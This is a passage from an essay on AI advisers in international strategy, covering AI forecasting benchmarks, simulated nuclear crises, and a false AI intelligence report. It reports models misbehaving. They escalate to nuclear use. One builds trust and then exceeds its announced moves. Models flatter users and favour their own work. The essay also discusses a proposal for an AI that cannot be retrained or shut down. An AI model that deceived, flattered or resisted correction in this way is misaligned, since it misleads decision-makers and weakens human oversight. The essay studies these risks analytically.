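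Cicero also wrote differently from people, which may have made it seem less honest. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) avoided this problem by using only human players and labelling some of them as AI. In groups of three, 2,234 Americans bargained over how to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third.

In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18 percent less than the others. The others left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from getting worse terms when they were included. The gap didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners. It was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person.

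This is a warning for a government that sends an AI system to negotiate, but less so for one that uses AI privately and sends an ambassador. The players had no reason to think the AI was a brilliant strategist and may have felt less need to be fair to a machine, so the experiment doesn't show how much a reputation for superior strategy would harm a government.

A state can make its promises more believable by making them harder to break. During the Cold War, the United States stationed hundreds of thousands of soldiers in West Germany, where a Soviet attack would have killed Americans from the start. A state could also pay in advance or accept inspections. C could have its own AI adviser check B's offers, which would restore some of C's ability to spot a trick, so B might have good reason to want C to have an excellent adviser.

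### Access to frontier models

A great power can offer its allies access to its best AI, or threaten to take it away. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, described this choice in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (July 2025). He wrote that a power that sees AI mainly as a weapon will share it with few others, while one that sees it mainly as a product will sell it widely. A third approach is to trade access for loyalty. The Biden administration's rules on exporting AI chips did this by giving a group of trusted countries much better access than the rest, but the United States has since withdrawn those rules.

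Leicht focuses mainly on middle powers, meaning advanced economies such as Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe that don't lead in AI but have something to bargain with. If both great powers restrict access to their best models, middle powers will have to choose a patron and prove that they can keep its secrets. If both sell freely, middle powers need only enough income to buy, and can deal with both. The choice is hardest if the United States restricts its models while China offers slightly worse ones cheaply. A country that picks the cheaper models may regret it if the restricted ones turn out to be essential for its security.

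How much loyalty a great power can gain by offering access to its AI models depends on the alternatives. The best Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, trail American ones by months. A country that lost access to American models might get only slightly worse ordinary advice, but it could do much worse at defending its computers against hackers, since the gap on hacking tests is far larger.

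Assuming that American companies will probably build superintelligence, the research organisation Forethought recommends that middle powers support the United States against China in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. They could make themselves harder to cut off by hosting data centres, using AI widely and investing in AI companies. They would also need an alternative, and Forethought thinks China is the only one. If Washington refused access, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that few governments would consider this today.

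Walt's theory suggests that this threat would be more believable from some countries than others. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China claims Taiwan as its territory, so few would believe Taiwan would side with Beijing to get a better language model. Japan and South Korea also have reasons to fear a stronger China. The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, is much farther from China.

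The theory also suggests that a great power may lose more allies by threatening to withdraw access to AI than it won by offering it. Walt found that aid did relatively little to win allies, and access to AI is a kind of aid. But cutting off an ally's access could make the great power look hostile, and countries ally with each other partly in response to perceived hostility.

Even a generous agreement has a commitment problem. A country that sends chips to the United States today may help it become so strong that it no longer needs allies, and the United States could then break its promise of access. Forethought suggests giving allies a "kill switch" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise. It also suggests building superintelligence so that it refuses to help attack or dominate other countries. But Forethought points out that for the promise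 to be binding, the United States would have to be unable to retrain, replace or shut down the system. Americans might reasonably think that giving an AI system that much power was worse than leaving the commitment problem unsolved.

A middle power also has to decide whose AI to ask. In the four-power example, C is valuable to both A and B, and a good adviser would tell it to make them bid against each other. If A supplies the adviser, C can't be sure of getting that advice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that companies supplying persuasive AI could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for. C could ask American and Chinese models the same question and look into any disagreement. It could also run a downloaded model on its own computers, where no foreign company could change it. That model would probably be some months behind the best, but this matters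 little when choosing an ally that C may have to live with for decades.

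## How good AI forecasts and strategic judgements are so far

A government that gets different answers from two AI advisers needs to know which has the better record. Forecasts are the easiest to score. If an adviser gives many events a 70 percent chance, anyone can later check whether about 70 percent of them happened. Advice to drop an ally is much harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had kept the ally.

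### Forecasts of the next few months

Researchers usually compare AI forecasters with superforecasters, the people who did best in large forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters.

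ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset questions" from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. "Market questions" come from public forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

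*How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking.

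The institute gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41 percent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it either, because a test with too few questions can produce high p-values even when accuracy differs.

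The human forecasts in the comparison are also old, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, thinks the comparison is unfair. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally work in teams, which do better. It also says that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are far from the problems the company's clients bring. In the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters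 say that AI does well where data are plentiful and struggles with geopolitics, where data are sparse.

The company also objects that AI systems may simply copy the market. ForecastBench shows them the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the price they were shown. None had, after a correction for the number of tests. (At the usual 5 percent threshold, 500 tests would produce about 25 false successes.) Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close, so the result doesn't show that people were better than AI systems.

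If an AI forecaster copies market odds, that is a more serious problem for a government than for a gambler, because a government may need forecasts of events that, unlike elections, have no betting market, such as the outcome of secret treaty talks between two foreign ministers.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest that addresses some of these complaints. Ten of its best human forecasters, the "Pros", answer the same questions as the AI systems, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the AI. In spring 2026 the Pros had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with each other. Metaculus compared the Pros' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten best AI systems. If an event happens, the AI team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the Pros' probability, so zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*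 (Wilson, 2026) added the latest season's results on 1 December.

| Season | AI team's average score against the Pros | Equivalent AI forecast when the Pros correctly say 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

Metaculus's Pros were still ahead in the summer, but by so little that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Good Judgment says the Pros lead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in either season of 2026. Its stronger point, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, is that the Pros are not superforecasters. No one has yet tested superforecasters, working as they normally do, against the best AI systems on the same questions at the same time.

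AI did even better in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone and ended on 5 September 2026. AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Still, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, changed his mind. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes AI as close to top human performance, though de Neufville also works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

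For questions that resolve within a few months, AI is about as good as very good human forecasters and much cheaper. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A foreign ministry could ask for forecasts on thousands of questions that it would never have paid people to study.

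### From predicting events to comparing choices

Leaders usually need to know how likely war would be if their government sent a fleet, offered a concession or did nothing. Each answer is a *conditional forecast*, a probability for an event given that another event or choice happens first.

AI was bad at conditional forecasts until recently. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post based on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that when the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts there expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, and wouldn't guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. They hoped to have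 better measurements within a few months.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government that uses it to choose what to do. Suppose there are 1,000 crises, 200 serious and 800 mild, and that sending a fleet cuts the risk of war by a fifth in both kinds. Governments mostly send fleets to the serious ones.

| | Crises with a fleet | Wars | Crises without a fleet | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
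| Serious | 160 | 64 (40%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 4 (4%) | 700 | 35 (5%) |
| All | 260 | 68 (26%) | 740 | 55 (7%) |

The correct forecast for the chance of war is 26 percent when a government sends a fleet and 7 percent when it doesn't. An adviser that relied only on these figures would wrongly recommend keeping the fleet at home. The leader needs a *causal* forecast, which compares what would happen in the same crisis with and without the fleet.

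An adviser could produce a causal forecast by making many conditional ones. It could estimate the risk separately for serious and mild crises, then for crises with and without a treaty, an election or a recent humiliation. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is impractical for a person but only moderately expensive for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten mentions that at least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method can't account for factors the adviser doesn't know about. If governments send fleets because of secret intelligence that an attack is coming, an adviser without that intelligence may still attribute the attack to the fleet.

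The differences between policies are also often small. Suppose the real risk of war is 10 percent under one policy and 13 percent under another, and the adviser's estimates are typically off by 5 points, independently of each other. The adviser will then recommend the riskier policy about one time in three. If both estimates are off by the same amount in the same direction, the errors cancel and it will recommend the safer one. A government therefore needs to know how accurately an adviser estimates the differences between policies, which the leaderboards don't measure.

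### Forecasts over years

Researchers can't wait 20 years to find out whether an AI system makes good 20-year forecasts. A developer can improve a system's short-term forecasts by running it repeatedly on past questions, giving it only the information available at the time. There are thousands of past questions with a four-month horizon, the length of the Metaculus Cup, but few past great-power rivalries to practise on. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the AI company Mantic, thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this rigorously.

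*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids the wait for real events by testing AI models' forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The researchers gave the models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns, up to turn 270. Then they let the game continue and scored the answers.

On yes-or-no questions, nine models had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, so the average model did worse than that over the two longer periods. Its error on numerical questions, such as how many cities a civilisation would have, was almost five times as large at 210 turns as at 30. The models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so they had no trouble reading the reports.

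The models also underestimated the risk of disasters. For each numerical question, a model gave a low value and put the chance of the real value falling below it at 10 percent. In a related analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, a civilisation's treasury fell below that value about half the time in the questions about the furthest future. An adviser with this fault would tell a government that its reserves were unlikely to fall below a certain level when the chance was about even.

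The game can also test causal forecasts directly. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing and let the altered game run. In one test they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 gold. On both tests, all nine models forecast slightly more accurately when they were told about the change, so they have some ability to work out consequences. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, and switching to a republic in a game with fixed rules is much simpler than doing so in a real country.

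These scores are weak evidence about today's advisers. The models included GPT-5.1 and o3, which are now well behind the best. Ten people who tried some of the numerical questions did little better than they would have by spreading their bets evenly, so the task may just be hard. The game's other players also follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt. In a real rivalry, such adaptation would probably make long forecasts worse.

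The pace of AI itself has been especially hard to predict. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, but it solved one within months. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, and this method has underestimated AI progress year after year. Some experts attribute these misses to a single run of bad luck, since AI's abilities tend to improve together and one mistake about them affects many forecasts. Whatever the cause, such errors matter for strategic advice because if a rival's lead in AI could become self-reinforcing, the right strategy depends on how soon that could happen.

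### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested the judgement of three AI models in a crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games.

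On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options on an "escalation ladder", an idea from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave each option a number that the models couldn't see.

| Options | Payne's values |
|---|---|
| Eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender | −5 to −95 |
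| Return all forces to where they started | 0 |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear warnings, deployments, demonstrations and threats | 125 to 350 |
| A limited nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
| Wider nuclear strikes on military targets | 575 and 725 |
| Threats to destroy cities | 850 and 950 |
| All-out nuclear war | 1000 |

The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Payne also added accidents, which sometimes pushed a nuclear move one to three steps higher than the model had chosen, and the opponent couldn't tell that the extra escalation was accidental.

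The scenario set a deadline in twelve games and no deadline in the other nine. GPT-5.2 behaved so differently with and without a deadline that Payne compares it to Jekyll and Hyde.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | Reached 450 or higher | Reached 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 7% |

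(The wins and losses leave out games that a model played against itself.)

Claude built trust by mostly doing what it had announced while the stakes were low, then went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. It often threatened cities but never chose all-out war. Gemini was erratic, and was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 avoided escalation when there was no deadline, even while it was losing, but under a deadline it used nuclear weapons late in the game to avoid defeat, although it tried to limit the strikes to military targets. It reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen.

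Payne's paper gives the same figure, 95 percent of games, for nuclear threats and for nuclear use. Both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached the level Payne labels tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21. The rates of tactical use for individual models are lower because a game counted even if only one side reached that level. News reports differ on whether the 95 percent refers to threats or use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats in its headline, while Payne's statement on the same page refers to use.

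The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high because it includes every move at 450 or above, and the moves at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, not strikes. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. But most of the games counted must have involved actual strikes. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne 2026), a shorter account of the study, also describes the use of battlefield nuclear weapons as near-universal.

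No model chose any of the eight concessions. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return all forces to where they started, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear moves.

### How much the crises reveal about advice

The rules probably explain some of this. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, so a concession usually meant losing ground, and the scoring didn't reward a compromise that left both countries intact. Several scenarios also described backing down as disastrous. In one, allies would defect, and in another, whoever struck first would probably survive. A cabinet that gave its adviser only such descriptions might get equally alarming advice.

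Winning isn't a good measure of judgement here, either. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, and one lost a little territory. Payne describes GPT-5.2's play without a deadline as passive, and it lost every such game against the other models. But most real leaders would prefer a small loss of territory to a victory that required nuclear strikes. No people played the same games for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. He says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the researchers framed the scenario.

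Much stronger models have since replaced all three that Payne tested, and 21 games are too few to settle how even the old ones behaved. More capable models may be more careful, but that isn't guaranteed. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the three at predicting its opponents and also the most likely to use nuclear weapons.

The deadline effect is the most worrying result for a government, because officials choose how to describe a problem. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one, though Payne can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of each scenario. An admiral who wanted support for an attack might get it by adding a date after which attacking would be too late. Holtzendorff's memorandum also included a deadline, the harvest of 1917.

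Claude also showed good judgement in a scenario that warned of an imminent nuclear attack. It noticed that its intelligence services had only moderate confidence and significant gaps in their information. It reasoned that acting on bad intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent, so its first move was to return its forces to their starting positions. Claude doubted the premise of the question, which Germany's leaders failed to do in January 1917.

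Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next move were within 50 points of the real one about two-thirds of the time, and GPT-5.2's about three-fifths. But when a deadline changed how GPT-5.2 behaved, opponents used to its restraint kept predicting restraint. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted another threat and was then destroyed by GPT-5.2. An adviser that is usually right about a rival could leave a government less prepared for a change in how that rival acts.

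### What persuades a model to recommend force

It is hard to tell from Payne's crisis games which facts most influenced the models' decisions. Maxim Chupilkin's *The Prompt War* (2025) tested this by changing the facts of a scenario one at a time. He asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether to launch a military intervention in 640 versions of the scenario, and ran each version 100 times. The models were most likely to intervene when the public at home supported it and victory was likely. Deaths among soldiers and civilians, economic damage and foreign condemnation each had only about half as much effect.

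That tests the models' priorities rather than their accuracy, since there is no correct answer to how many deaths an intervention is worth. A leader may not share those priorities. The results were similar across the three companies' models, so a cabinet that consulted all of them might mistake their shared priorities for independent agreement. An adviser could reduce this risk by giving its estimates of casualties and success separately from its recommendation, so that people can decide for themselves how much weight to give each.

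### Judging plans and doing research

Choosing investments is also part of strategy, and here AI has done well against people. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), by Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde, had models and people predict which of 30 American technology ventures would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The campaigns were still running, so nobody could look up the answer. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put nearly four out of five pairs of ventures in the right order, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one. The human evaluators, including 346 experienced managers, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45.

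With only 30 ventures, the model's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, but even the bottom of that range is above the best human result. The managers were online recruits, though, and may have tried less hard than they would with their own company's money. A government choosing between weapons programmes also has to wait years for results and, unlike a Kickstarter campaign, faces a rival that will try to make its choice a bad one.

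Ranking finished proposals is easier than producing one. In November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and had staff grade the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two versions of Claude matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. These are serious weaknesses in an adviser, whose job is largely to tell a leader which facts matter most.

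The test also suggests that a government can't choose an adviser from benchmark results alone. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of general capability, yet Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent on the research tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Models' rankings in the Freeciv forecasts correlated at only about 0.43 with their rankings on ForecastBench. A ministry would learn more by giving several models its own past problems, with later information removed, and having experienced staff grade the answers.

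A government should not leave the grading of plans to AI models. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, so an AI adviser might choose its own plan over a better one from the foreign ministry.

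## Whether leaders would use the advice, and whom the adviser would serve

Even an adviser with an excellent record matters only if someone in power acts on its advice. Governments already use AI for a lot of analysis and some planning, but there is very little public evidence that it has changed a leader's mind.

### What governments do now

The United States has disclosed the most. Its Defense Department says more than 1.3 million people used its chatbot service, GenAI.mil, within five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts (TechRadar, *'It almost started a war'*). That is roughly 15 to 75 prompts per person, so the average user wasn't relying on it for much. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) saw little sign of a revolution in office work at the Pentagon.

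Commanders describe heavier use in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Election Deniers Are in Retreat*. El Español's *Trump preguntó a Grok, la IA de Musk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said in June that the department had used a government version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to help deploy forces and select targets. Daitzman, in *When a Guess Becomes a Target*, cautions that the public record doesn't establish that Grok chose targets or authorised strikes. Even if it did, choosing targets is a very different task from advising a president on whether to fight.

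In the best-known report of a leader asking a chatbot a strategic question, *TIME* wrote in October 2026 that President Trump had spent hours questioning Grok during a meeting with Musk in December 2025. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok predicted that many would welcome it. *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* (Tomazin, 2026) reports that American forces seized Maduro in January, crowds celebrated, and Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

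Bot Mutiny's *Before the Venezuela Raid, Trump Asked Musk's Grok How Venezuelans Would React* (2026) notes that the story rests on anonymous officials, and that *TIME* printed no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. Grok may also have made no difference. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Capture de Maduro* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2025 Trump had already confirmed authorising secret CIA operations in Venezuela. El Español adds that in June special forces had rehearsed an assault on Maduro's bunker, and that *TIME* doesn't say Grok recommended the capture.

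The forecast is also weak evidence of good judgement. Maduro was so unpopular that most informed people would have given the same answer. It was harder to predict who would govern afterwards, and Tomazin notes that by October Venezuelans still hadn't had a free election. A leader impressed by the correct forecast may trust the same chatbot too much on harder questions.

Most of the evidence about China concerns what people there want to build. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* draws on Chinese military writings, patents and procurement records, and warns that these don't necessarily represent official policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one private firm, Jing'an, says it tracked more than 100 American warships in early 2026, but that American officials doubt such firms can penetrate stealth communications.

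A system that Sun Yat-sen University unveiled in April 2026 comes closer to giving strategic advice. It simulates more than 10,000 people from a claimed 18 countries, predicts how they would react to events, and helps work out what China should say to them, according to an article excerpted in RealClearDefense's *Of Decent Dissent*. We can't tell from the launch whether any Chinese official has followed the system's suggestions.

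Russia has revealed the least. The report that RIA Novosti carried was about how officials should use AI. RealClearDefense lists a September 2026 article on Russia's use of American-built AI for drones, cyberattacks and fake news, none of which involves advising a leader.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

The clearest case of bad AI analysis reaching military commanders is a false report that circulated in the American military in spring 2026, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the incident on 18 September.

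An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Officials discovered the mistake only when they looked at the intelligence more closely, shortly before the planned operation.

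Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the number of people behind most of CNN's claims.

| Claim | CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | 4 |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | 2 |
| Military aircraft were in the air | 2 |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | 1 |
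| Similar AI errors have happened elsewhere in American intelligence | 1 |

All of these sources are anonymous. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN, and a defence official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports. Many other outlets repeated CNN's story, but their coverage doesn't add confirmation. Three Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, and an investigation could answer many of these questions.

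Four sources are reasonably good evidence that a false report prompted an operation. The claim that it nearly started a war is one person's opinion, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest.

Human analysts also make serious mistakes, as they did over Iraq's weapons in 2002. The chatbot's error was dangerous partly because the finished report looked like any other. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* also relays CNN's findings that younger analysts tend to trust AI too readily and that the military has no single standard for checking AI output. A president's AI adviser might also have accepted the report and based a plan on it.

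### Flattery, false agreement and false precision

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University who studies how leaders make decisions in crises, warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* (2026) that leaders may get their own assumptions back from AI, presented as objective analysis. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises the argument: this can happen because people built the models and trained them on human writing, and because leaders' beliefs shape the questions they ask. For example, a president who asks how to make a blockade work will get a plan for a blockade, and may never ask whether to impose one.

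Models also tend to flatter. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants rated flattering answers as better, which gives developers a reason to keep the flattery.

Presidents may be especially likely to dismiss advice they dislike. A politician usually reaches the top after a long run of victories, which builds confidence. Some of the people around a president want to undermine him, so he can struggle to tell honest disagreement from sabotage. With an AI adviser, he could also rephrase the question or switch models until he got the answer he wanted.

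Yarhi-Milo also worries about "synthetic consensus". The CIA, the State Department and the armed services may agree only because they all rely on the same few models. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a ship is carrying nuclear parts. Five agencies assess it, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If all five independently conclude that the parts are on board, the chance rises to 99 percent. If all five repeat one model's conclusion, they amount to a single assessment, and the chance rises to only 31 percent.

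Intelligence agencies had this problem before AI. American claims about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. AI could make the problem more common, because one model can contribute to thousands of reports on unrelated subjects.

Yarhi-Milo also thinks a single probability can hide disagreement that a leader needs to hear. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama's advisers had seen much the same evidence but disagreed about whether bin Laden was in the house. Their reported estimates ran from about 40 percent to 95 percent. She imagines an AI system combining their views into 63.7 percent, which would look precise but conceal why they disagreed.

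A hypothetical version shows how that could lead to a worse decision. The advisers disagree because they don't know whether a courier still works for bin Laden, and the odds are even. The chance that bin Laden is in the house is 95 percent if the courier still works for him and 35 percent if he doesn't, which averages to 65 percent. If a successful raid has a value of 1 and a raid on the wrong house has a value of −1.5, raiding now has an expected value of 0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 1.5, or about 0.13. Checking on the courier first, and raiding only if he still works for bin Laden, has an expected value of about 0.44. A president who saw only the 65 percent couldn't tell that it was better to check first.

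An AI adviser could easily give the president the whole breakdown, so the fault is in how people use it. Yarhi-Milo wants AI to act as a "benevolent antagonist" that builds the strongest competing explanations and separates facts from inferences. A government could require this of its adviser, but it couldn't make the president read past the first line. In a crisis, the president may not have time to read further, and Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information just when they have to decide.

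### People who follow AI and people who ignore it

Experiments have found that people sometimes trust algorithmic advice too much and sometimes too little. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to estimate a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise. People moved 45 percent of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent when they thought it came from other people. But national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their job gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experienced diplomats in a foreign ministry might also discount such advice.

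In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 people in nine countries a task closer to military work, identifying aircraft with help from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. So a short training course could lead officials to rely too much on an AI adviser before they learned to use it well.

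Skilled people can also follow bad advice on business strategy. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave consultants from Boston Consulting Group a case in which GPT-4 was likely to mislead them. The consultants had to combine a company's figures with interview notes to recommend where the company should invest. About 84 percent of those working without AI got the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those using it. Today's models would probably solve that case, but they still fail on harder ones, and their users may be no better at noticing the mistakes.

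Shaw and Nave (2026), who popularised the term "cognitive surrender", secretly controlled whether an AI assistant gave right or wrong answers to reasoning puzzles. Compared with people who had no assistant, people with one were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. On those figures, the assistant improves overall accuracy if it is right more than 37.5 percent of the time.

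That result supports using an adviser even if leaders trust it too much, but it depends on treating all mistakes as equally serious. An adviser might be right about 99 trade disputes and wrong about one nuclear crisis. Leaders have staff who can check an answer, and they have more reason to be careful than people solving puzzles. But Shaw and Nave found that paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the effect.

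Leaders who trust an adviser too little waste good advice. In the trading game described earlier, players often changed or ignored proposals that were better than their own. To learn when to overrule an adviser, leaders need practice on many decisions whose results are known. Heads of government make few such decisions, so their staff would have to do most of the practising.

### The hope that good advisers would make leaders more careful

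Ben Goldhaber, who writes about AI and forecasting, is more hopeful. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, he imagines advisers that people trust with good reason, because the advisers use reliable methods to find the truth. They also share enough of those methods to trust each other's reasoning. If an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" is dangerous, he thinks such advisers would recommend avoiding one, and governments could coordinate around that advice. He doesn't want developers to build in this conclusion, because people would then have no reason to trust it.

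In one scenario, every government consults such advisers. Each understands what its rivals can do and knows they are getting similar advice, so none attacks or races ahead out of confusion. Shulman argues that honest advice would show leaders how a policy could make them lose power, which suggests they might welcome some warnings.

Whether shared advice is enough depends on what a government could gain by racing alone. Suppose two governments each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 0 if both race. A government that holds back while its rival races gets −1.

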